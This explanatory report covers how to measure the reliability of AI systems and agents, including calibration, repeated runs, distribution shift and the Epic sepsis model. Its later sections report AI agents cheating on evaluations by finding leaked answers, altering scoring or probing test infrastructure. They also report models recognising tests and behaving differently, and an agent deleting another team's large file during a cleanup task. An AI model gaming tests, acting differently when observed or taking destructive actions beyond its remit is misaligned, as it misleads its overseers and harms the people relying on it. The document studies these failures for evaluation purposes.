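The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to check a right one. If it is nine times as bad, the hospital should accept an answer only if its probability of being right is above 90%. Subramani and colleagues use this reasoning to score confidence by how good the resulting decisions are, from 0 if every decision is wrong to 1 if every decision is right. At a threshold of 50%, the hospital accepts all of System A's answers, and System A scores 0.70 while System B scores 0.90. At 90%, the hospital checks everything from System A and only the low-confidence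 answers from System B, and the scores are 0.79 and 0.85. At 96%, a doctor has to check every answer from both systems, so they are equally useful.

Such a rule needs discrimination, so that a threshold can separate the answers worth checking from the rest, and calibration, so that the hospital can tell what error rate a threshold will produce. System B got 65 of its 70 answers at 95% confidence right, or 93%, and the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 2% to 16%. The hospital would need many more cases to know whether the rule meets a limit of, say, 5% errors among unchecked answers. For very high confidences, such as 99.9%, the rule of three means a tester needs thousands of such answers without an error. The test cases also have to resemble the hospital's own patients, and the doctors have to act on the confidence they see.

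Good calibration does not show that a system is right often enough to meet a requirement such as the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy". A system that is right on 30% of cases and always states 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital that refers all its cases to doctors gains nothing from using it. Good calibration also does not rule out serious errors at high confidence. Five of System B's wrong answers have a confidence of 95%, and under the hospital's rule no doctor will check them. If any of them could be a missed large collapsed lung, the hospital still needs its separate limit on such misses.

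## What do repeated and altered tests add?

Testers usually calculate error rates and calibration scores from one run of each test case. One run is enough for many predictive models, which always give the same output for the same input. Language models and AI agents can give different results when a request is repeated or slightly reworded. Testers can measure this variation by running each task several times and by altering the inputs.

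### Why one run per task is not enough

Suppose a hospital uses the same 100 requests to test two agents that reschedule appointments. Agent A always handles 60 of the requests correctly and always fails on the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every request. If the hospital runs each request once, both agents score about 60%. But staff can learn which requests to keep away from Agent A, while they have to check everything Agent B does.

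Running each request several times shows the difference. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a whole benchmark, testers average these values over the tasks.

| | Success rate on one run | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
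| Agent A (always right on 60 requests, always wrong on 40) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B (60% chance on every request) | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Agent C (90% chance on every request) | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. With an average of 90%, pass^5 can range from 59%, if the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, to 90%, if it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks.

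Pass@k is suitable when someone can pick out a correct result from several attempts, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that works. Pass^k is more relevant when every result takes effect, as with booking appointments. Reporting only pass@5 can make an erratic agent look almost perfect.

Five runs are too few to show that an agent is dependable on any one task. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three.

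### A study of 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions taken from GAIA require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask the agent to book, change or cancel flights.

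Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. The remaining variation came from technical sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers. They warn that their results may overestimate reliability in practice, because agents sometimes need a higher temperature to be as accurate as possible.

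They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they made the agent's tools fail at random or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

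| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when the wording changes |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and how serious the violations are |

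The overall score averages the first three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

This score does not measure reliability in the ISO sense. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics a working operationalisation. They argue that the engineering definition can't yet be applied to agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. But a hospital that uses one agent for one job can specify all three.

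### Results by dimension

Over the 24 months of releases, the overall scores improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Consistency was low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. A score of 1 means that all five runs of every task had the same outcome. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

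Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, but the test was mild. The test software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. A fault therefore reached the agent in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a day when the hospital's booking system is down.

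Rewording the task made more difference. Prompt robustness scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. For example, an agent that normally gets 75% of tasks right and has a score of 0.84 would get 63% right after rewording. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench, where few sequences of actions make sense and a slight misreading does less damage.

A drop in accuracy shows sensitivity to wording only if the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original. In one of the paper's examples, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer with three bags in total, though this example used a stronger paraphrasing setting than the main results. An agent that books fewer checked bags for the second customer may have understood the request correctly. The automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed stray formatting and very short paraphrases but did not compare meanings,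 so a tester who copies the method should check a sample of paraphrases by hand.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents on GAIA have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent in the tracker gets 80.0% of tasks right but has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which results to check. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence had no visible relationship to which tasks they had got right.

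Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. Its newest models dated from April and May, so it had no results for models released in November, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Its newest results fit the earlier pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

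### Errors in the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues corrected several errors after releasing the first version of their paper. Those errors show how an evaluation can produce precise figures that do not measure what they should.

One error was in the formula for outcome consistency. As Princeton's *Methodology* page explained at the time, the score for a task with success rate p over K runs was

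1 − s² / [p(1 − p)],

where s² is the sample variance of the results, and the software replaced negative scores with zero. But for results that are either pass or fail, s² always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), so with five runs the fraction is 1.25 whatever the value of p. Unless all five runs agreed, the formula gave −0.25, which became 0. Four successes out of five scored the same as three out of five. The metric was really the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

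Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected formula is

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)².

A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36, one with three scores 0.04, and one with five or none scores 1. According to the tracker, the original error came from how the team estimated the variance. Changing only that would not have helped, because the fraction would have been exactly 1 and every task with both passes and failures would still have scored 0. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have.

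The correction matters to anyone quoting the earlier figures. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The tracker's scores are higher, though new models and other corrections may explain part of the difference.

Even the corrected score is not evidence of reliability by itself, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that gets 71.1% right scores 0.71. Pass^k does not have this problem, since an agent that always fails scores 0. The corrected score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.20 on average, because the results rarely split evenly between successes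 and failures.

The agents could also find the answers to GAIA. When the team audited its software, it found three ways:

- The folder that the agent could open included a file with the correct answer.
- The paths of attached files contained the name of the benchmark, which revealed that the task was a test.
- Some websites host the questions and answers, and agents often went straight to them.

The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common websites. An agent that copies a leaked answer can succeed on every run, however the testers word the question, so a leak can inflate accuracy, consistency and robustness together. The audit also found that a missing software component made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. This lowered their accuracy, but failing every time counts as perfect consistency.

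In 2025, other researchers found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Compared with the full set, accuracy rose for all agents and calibration clearly improved, as one would expect with the wrong labels removed. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong answer key can make a good agent fail on every run, which still counts as consistent.

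Removing the faulty tasks left only 26, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Running each task five times gives 130 results, but these are clustered by task, so the effective sample size is much smaller.

### Is reliability just capability?

Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. Measuring reliability separately can show this difference. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the separate measurement would be unnecessary for a model that always succeeds, since it is automatically consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

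In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues consider a more moderate version of the objection, that users might tolerate unpredictable errors from an agent that is right 99% of the time. They reply that autonomous work with high stakes would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. The X-ray example supports them, since software that reads 1,000 images a day with 99.9% accuracy would still make an error on most days.

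However, the tracker's figures give the objection some support. Its four most accurate agents also have the four highest overall scores, and its least accurate agent has the lowest. Across all 15 agents, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the overall score is about 0.88. The formulas partly explain this. The Brier score improves as an agent becomes more accurate, even if its calibration and discrimination stay the same, and so does (2p − 1)² once p is above 50%. The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended.

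The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy is also hard to support, because the two have different scales. Overall reliability scores run only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, so a small rise in reliability may matter as much as a large rise in accuracy. The essay acknowledges that slower progress is not necessarily slow, and that a straight-line projection would have agents reaching 100% reliability in three years. It rejects that projection on the grounds that going from 99% to 99.9% will probably be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Results for individual metrics, such as discrimination on GAIA, are better evidence that a more accurate agent can lack a property its users need.

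The results may also not apply to other tasks or agents. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and they used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. According to a review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, developers mostly improve reliability through the scaffold, for example by adding retries or points where a person has to approve an action. The same model could get quite different results with another scaffold, so a hospital should test the complete agent it plans to use.

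The reviewer also questions the use of an AI judge whose reliability is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to add measures that people have checked. They have a better answer to the reviewer's objection that models are poor at reporting their own confidence. Most users of commercial models have no other practical way to get a confidence score, so a deployer would rely on these self-reports.

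The reviewer's last main objection is that equal weights do not suit every use. A bank would care more about broken rules than about variable running costs. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics, and that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. For a reliability requirement, setting a separate minimum for each property that matters is simpler, because in an average a good score on one property can make up for a bad score on another.

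### Passes obtained by cheating

Passing a test is evidence of reliability only if the system did the task. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the test instead, for example by finding the answer online or altering the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or cheating, though "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

When a model cheats on a test, the result can be impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Research & Development World reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.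 Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR was trying to measure what the model can do, and a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The choice is easier for a reliability requirement. A run in which the agent cheats is a failure because the agent has not performed as required, but finding all such runs is difficult.

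The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the language model that AISI used to search the records may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff therefore also read records by hand before publishing results about a model's abilities.

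*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can inflate a score. In an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models passed only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after receiving such instructions, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. An earlier audit by NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of records from a similar benchmark. A low reported rate of cheating is therefore convincing only if the testers explain how they looked for it.

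The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The scenarios include ordinary work, such as freeing up space in shared file storage, where one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

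These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model, but the rates depend on how tempting the 25 scenarios are, so a rate of 0.8% does not mean that the agent would cheat on 0.8% of a hospital's bookings. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which makes the estimate for these scenarios more precise but does not test new kinds of temptation. It also keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data. This prevents the kind of leak that affected GAIA but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are realistic.

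An agent's rate of cheating can also change when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had seen no earlier work. A low rate from tests of single agents is therefore poor evidence about agents that can read one another's work. Such agents' runs are also not independent, so multiplying their success rates, as the pass^k formula does, can give the wrong result.

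### Systems that recognise a test

Even when a system passes a test without cheating, the result can also be misleading if the system recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in use. Tests often contain clues, such as fictional company names, unusually tidy files or, in GAIA, the benchmark's name in a file path.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of the cases it takes for real work. Its failure rate in the test will be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. Running the test more often only makes the estimate of 0.1% more precise. If the model passes 3,000 cases without a failure, only about 300 of them are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the rule of three supports a claim that the failure rate in use is at most 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000.

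Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately do badly on a test. Forkast reports that when the model tried to work out what the test was for, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time. Acting on a wrong guess can make a model's results worse, or just harder to interpret, so testers cannot correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

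Testers can run the same task with and without an obvious clue that it is a test, such as the benchmark's name, and compare the failure rates. If the rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on the clue, and the version without it is the better evidence. If they don't, the model may have ignored the clue, or it may have recognised both versions from something the testers overlooked. Building tasks from records of real work can make tests harder to recognise. Testers can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate on similar tasks in use. A large difference would be a warning sign, although it could also arise because the tasks in use were harder or the conditions had changed.

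## Does test evidence still hold when conditions change?

Even a system that treats tests and real work alike can do worse in use, because the cases may be different. A provider might test X-ray software on last year's scans from three hospitals, while the buyer needs to know how it will perform on next year's scans from a fourth. Statisticians can correct a test result for some of these differences, but only by making assumptions that the test data cannot confirm.

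### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, such as a scan, y the right answer and f the system. A loss function ℓ gives each output a penalty, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the test cases come from a distribution P, the test estimates the expected loss

L_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)].

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, the expected loss is the error rate. The requirement applies to L_Q(f), the expected loss when cases come from Q, the distribution of cases in use. Confidence intervals and the rule of three show only how precisely a test estimates L_P(f), where P is the distribution of the test cases. Adding more cases from P does not bring the estimate any closer to L_Q(f).

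*Distribution shift* is a difference between P and Q. Researchers distinguish three basic kinds:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | How likely each answer is for a given input | More scans come from portable machines |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | What the inputs look like for a given outcome | Fewer patients have a collapsed lung |
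| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and outcomes | Possibly the whole mix of inputs | After a recession, loan applicants with the same income and history default more often |

A tester can correct for covariate shift by weighting each test case by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that are more common in use than in testing count for more. The X-ray software that was right on 95% of all test scans was right on 97% of those from fixed machines and 77% of those from portable ones. At a hospital where 40% of scans come from portable machines, its corrected accuracy is 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 77%, or 89%.

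This calculation assumes that the test included every kind of input that occurs in use, because no weight can make up for a type of scanner that the test left out. It also assumes that the software is as accurate on each kind of scan as it was in the test, which may be false if the new hospital's bedside patients are sicker in ways that the tester did not record. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that the usual corrections for text models also handle only the differences that a tester can observe. They calculate how poor a model's performance could be for a given strength of unobserved differences. Without labelled cases from the new setting, somebody has to judge how strong those differences are.

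### When a condition becomes rarer

Label shift can make one measure much worse without changing others. Suppose a detector has a *sensitivity* (the medical name for recall) of 95% and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of the cases without the condition. The table shows its results on 20,000 cases in two settings.

| | 10% of cases positive | 0.5% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
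| Positive cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| Positive cases found | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alarms | 900 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 68% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The detector has not changed, and neither has its accuracy. But in the second setting there are so few positive cases that false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of positive cases, the share of alarms that are right is

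sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

A hospital that knows its own π can therefore work out this figure from the provider's sensitivity and specificity. It can also correct the probabilities that a model outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction as a shift in the log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − ln[π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If the model gave a case a 68% probability of being positive when 10% of cases were positive, the corrected probability is about 9% when 0.5% of cases are positive.

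Both corrections assume that positive cases look the same in the two settings. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) explains that this assumption suits situations where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Even then, it can fail if, for example, a screening programme finds milder cases than a specialist clinic. A detector tested at the clinic could have lower sensitivity in the programme.

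### What old data cannot show

A hospital has to know which kind of shift it faces, because different kinds need different corrections. The inputs alone may not show which kind it is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the whole test distribution and the whole distribution of inputs in use is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use. If the right answers in use are unknown, the tester also needs an assumption that fixes how they depend on the inputs.

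The detector in the table shows why. It raised an alarm in 14% of cases in the test and 5.45% in use. Two explanations fit this drop equally well. The share of positive cases may have fallen to 0.5%, in which case only 9% of alarms are right. Or the mix of cases may have changed in a way that leaves 68% of alarms right, as in the test. The hospital can find out which by checking 20 alarms, since about two would be correct under the first explanation and about 14 under the second.

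Concept shift may not even change the alarm rate. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explains that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, a performance estimate based only on inputs will not change, although performance may have become arbitrarily bad. A bank that tests its loan model on five years of old loans learns how income and credit history were related to default in those years, but no analysis of those loans can rule out that the relation has since changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned.

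Some methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases, including one by Garg and colleagues that uses the model's confidence. If the X-ray software is right on 95% of test scans, the tester finds the confidence level that 95% of those scans exceed. If only 88% of the new hospital's scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy there is 88%. In experiments on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues also prove that it must fail for some shifts. An obvious case is a model that remains confident after the relation between scans and correct diagnoses has changed. The method can therefore give useful warning of a drop in accuracy, but a high estimate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

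### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States have long had these problems with a model that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes health records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified only 183 of the sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

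Part of this drop comes from a difference in what was measured (construct validity) rather than from distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but measured something else. This difference would have produced a gap even at the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

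Differences between hospitals within one study are better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Label shift alone cannot explain this range, because AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is. The patients must have differed in ways that affected the model's performance, or the hospitals must have recorded their data differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

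Conditions can also change quickly within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Within three weeks of that case, daily alerts were 43% higher than three weeks before it, though the number of patients had fallen by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and may have needed more alerts. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the model had become worse. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

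Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This is a clear improvement, but all four systems had adjusted the model, so the result applies only to locally adjusted models. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and the improvement does not apply to them.

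The new version also needs local settings. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the cut-off at 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another at 37. At those cut-offs, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The AUC of 0.82 at Michigan does not cover 30% of the sepsis cases there, which the study had to exclude because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available to the model.

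The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in another health system. With the same patients and the same scores, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three official definitions they used. That range is almost as wide as the one Wong and colleagues found between health systems. Under the definition that gave 0.89 for all visits, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. A hospital that plans to use the model only for admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

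Using a model can change the relation it learned between inputs and outcomes. In the four-system study, patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the sites had already been using the old version and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new one arrived.

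### Confidence under shift

If a system's confidence fell in step with its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, a hospital could still use that confidence to decide which cases a doctor should check. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early study of whether this happens. The researchers tested networks much older than current language models on images, text and online advertisements. They distorted two image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They compared several ways of obtaining confidence scores, including *temperature scaling*, which makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount chosen using undistorted cases, and an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

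The table shows calibration errors (ECE) for CIFAR-10, the smaller image collection. A quarter of the distorted versions had errors below the figure in the first column, and a quarter had errors above the figure in the last column.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

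Temperature scaling has the lowest error in the first column, but the ensemble has lower error on the harder versions. On the advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median error of 0.113 compared with 0.097. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test cases does not usually mean good calibration on shifted ones. The ranking of methods can also change, so a provider that picks the best-calibrated method on its own test set may pick the wrong one for the hospital.

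Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence scores on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested them on another, where its method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant that did well without any shift did worse than the main method under every kind of shift, and worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence more accurately. The benefit extended to general knowledge and science questions, though calibration there was still imperfect. Methods have improved, but a deployer still needs a calibration score measured on its own kind of questions.

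### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A system that uses *conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The method mathematically guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a tester has 99 cases with known answers. The tester scores each case, for example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The tester uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new case, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

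The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases, old and new, is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The set contains the right answer if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability. This holds even for a bad model, which just returns larger sets. But if the new cases are harder than the old ones, their scores will tend to have high ranks and the sets will miss the right answer more than 10% of the time. The 90% is also an average, so the sets can contain the right answer much less often for a small group.

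Exchangeability can fail even when the questions do not change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions. They varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the models' parameters, which operators often reduce to save memory. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with a target of 90% and one fixed configuration in use, coverage averaged 90.2% if the tester had set the threshold under that configuration. If the tester had set it under one of the 11 other configurations, coverage was 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the model's most probable answer, so a correct answer that is not the most probable more easily drops out of the set. The effect varied between models and datasets, and coverage sometimes exceeded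 the target.

One remedy is to compute a threshold for every configuration and use the highest. This makes the sets larger and restores the guarantee only for the configurations the tester included. For changes in the questions, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to test prompts that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage in its experiments. This is a form of the correction for covariate shift, so it can still fail if the correct answers to the questions change.

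### Updates, new tools and edited prompts

Old test results cannot be assumed to hold for a new version of a system, even if its users and their cases stay the same. An AI agent's version includes more than its model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the prompt, the stored memory, the tools, the surrounding program and the permissions, all of which can change while the model stays the same. A new tool also makes new failures possible. Tests of an agent that could only read a hospital's calendar don't show whether it will delete appointments by mistake once it can edit the calendar.

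After an update, testers can build on earlier results by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old X-ray software is right on 95% of 2,000 scans. The new version gets 30 scans wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong. Its accuracy is half a percentage point lower, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Testing the versions on separate sets of 2,000 scans would give an interval about twice as wide. A hospital that tolerates a loss of at most one point still could not accept the update yet, because the interval includes larger losses. It should also look at the 30 new errors, because they might all be on children's scans.

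Lonkar adds that testers must freeze the new version before they draw the test cases, and that they need fresh cases once a developer has used the results to improve it. They should also keep comparing new versions with a fixed reference, because small permitted losses add up. If each comparison allows a loss of two points and the reference has changed five times, the current version may be 12 points worse than the original even though every version passed its test.

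These safeguards need many cases. In Lonkar's simulations, the procedure used one set of cases to check the update and another to check the automatic grader. When the grader strongly favoured the updates, a procedure without the grader check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates, while the full procedure accepted none. But with 5,000 cases in each set, the full procedure approved only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000 in each set, it approved them all. Lonkar did not test the procedure on a real agent. A company that edits its prompts every week could hardly run it for each edit, but it could group its edits into occasional releases, or test small changes on fewer cases and accept more uncertainty.

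### Naming the conditions and setting an expiry date

The phrase "under given conditions" in the definition of reliability is useful only if somebody can check whether the conditions still hold. A hospital could write its requirement for the X-ray software like this:

- **Cases:** chest scans of adults from two named types of scanner, with at most 40% from portable machines.
- **Outcome:** a large collapsed lung, by a written definition that two radiologists apply.
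- **Frequency:** between 0.5% and 2% of scans show one.
- **System:** a numbered version of the software, with a stated cut-off and settings.
- **Performance:** the software flags at least 95% of large collapsed lungs.

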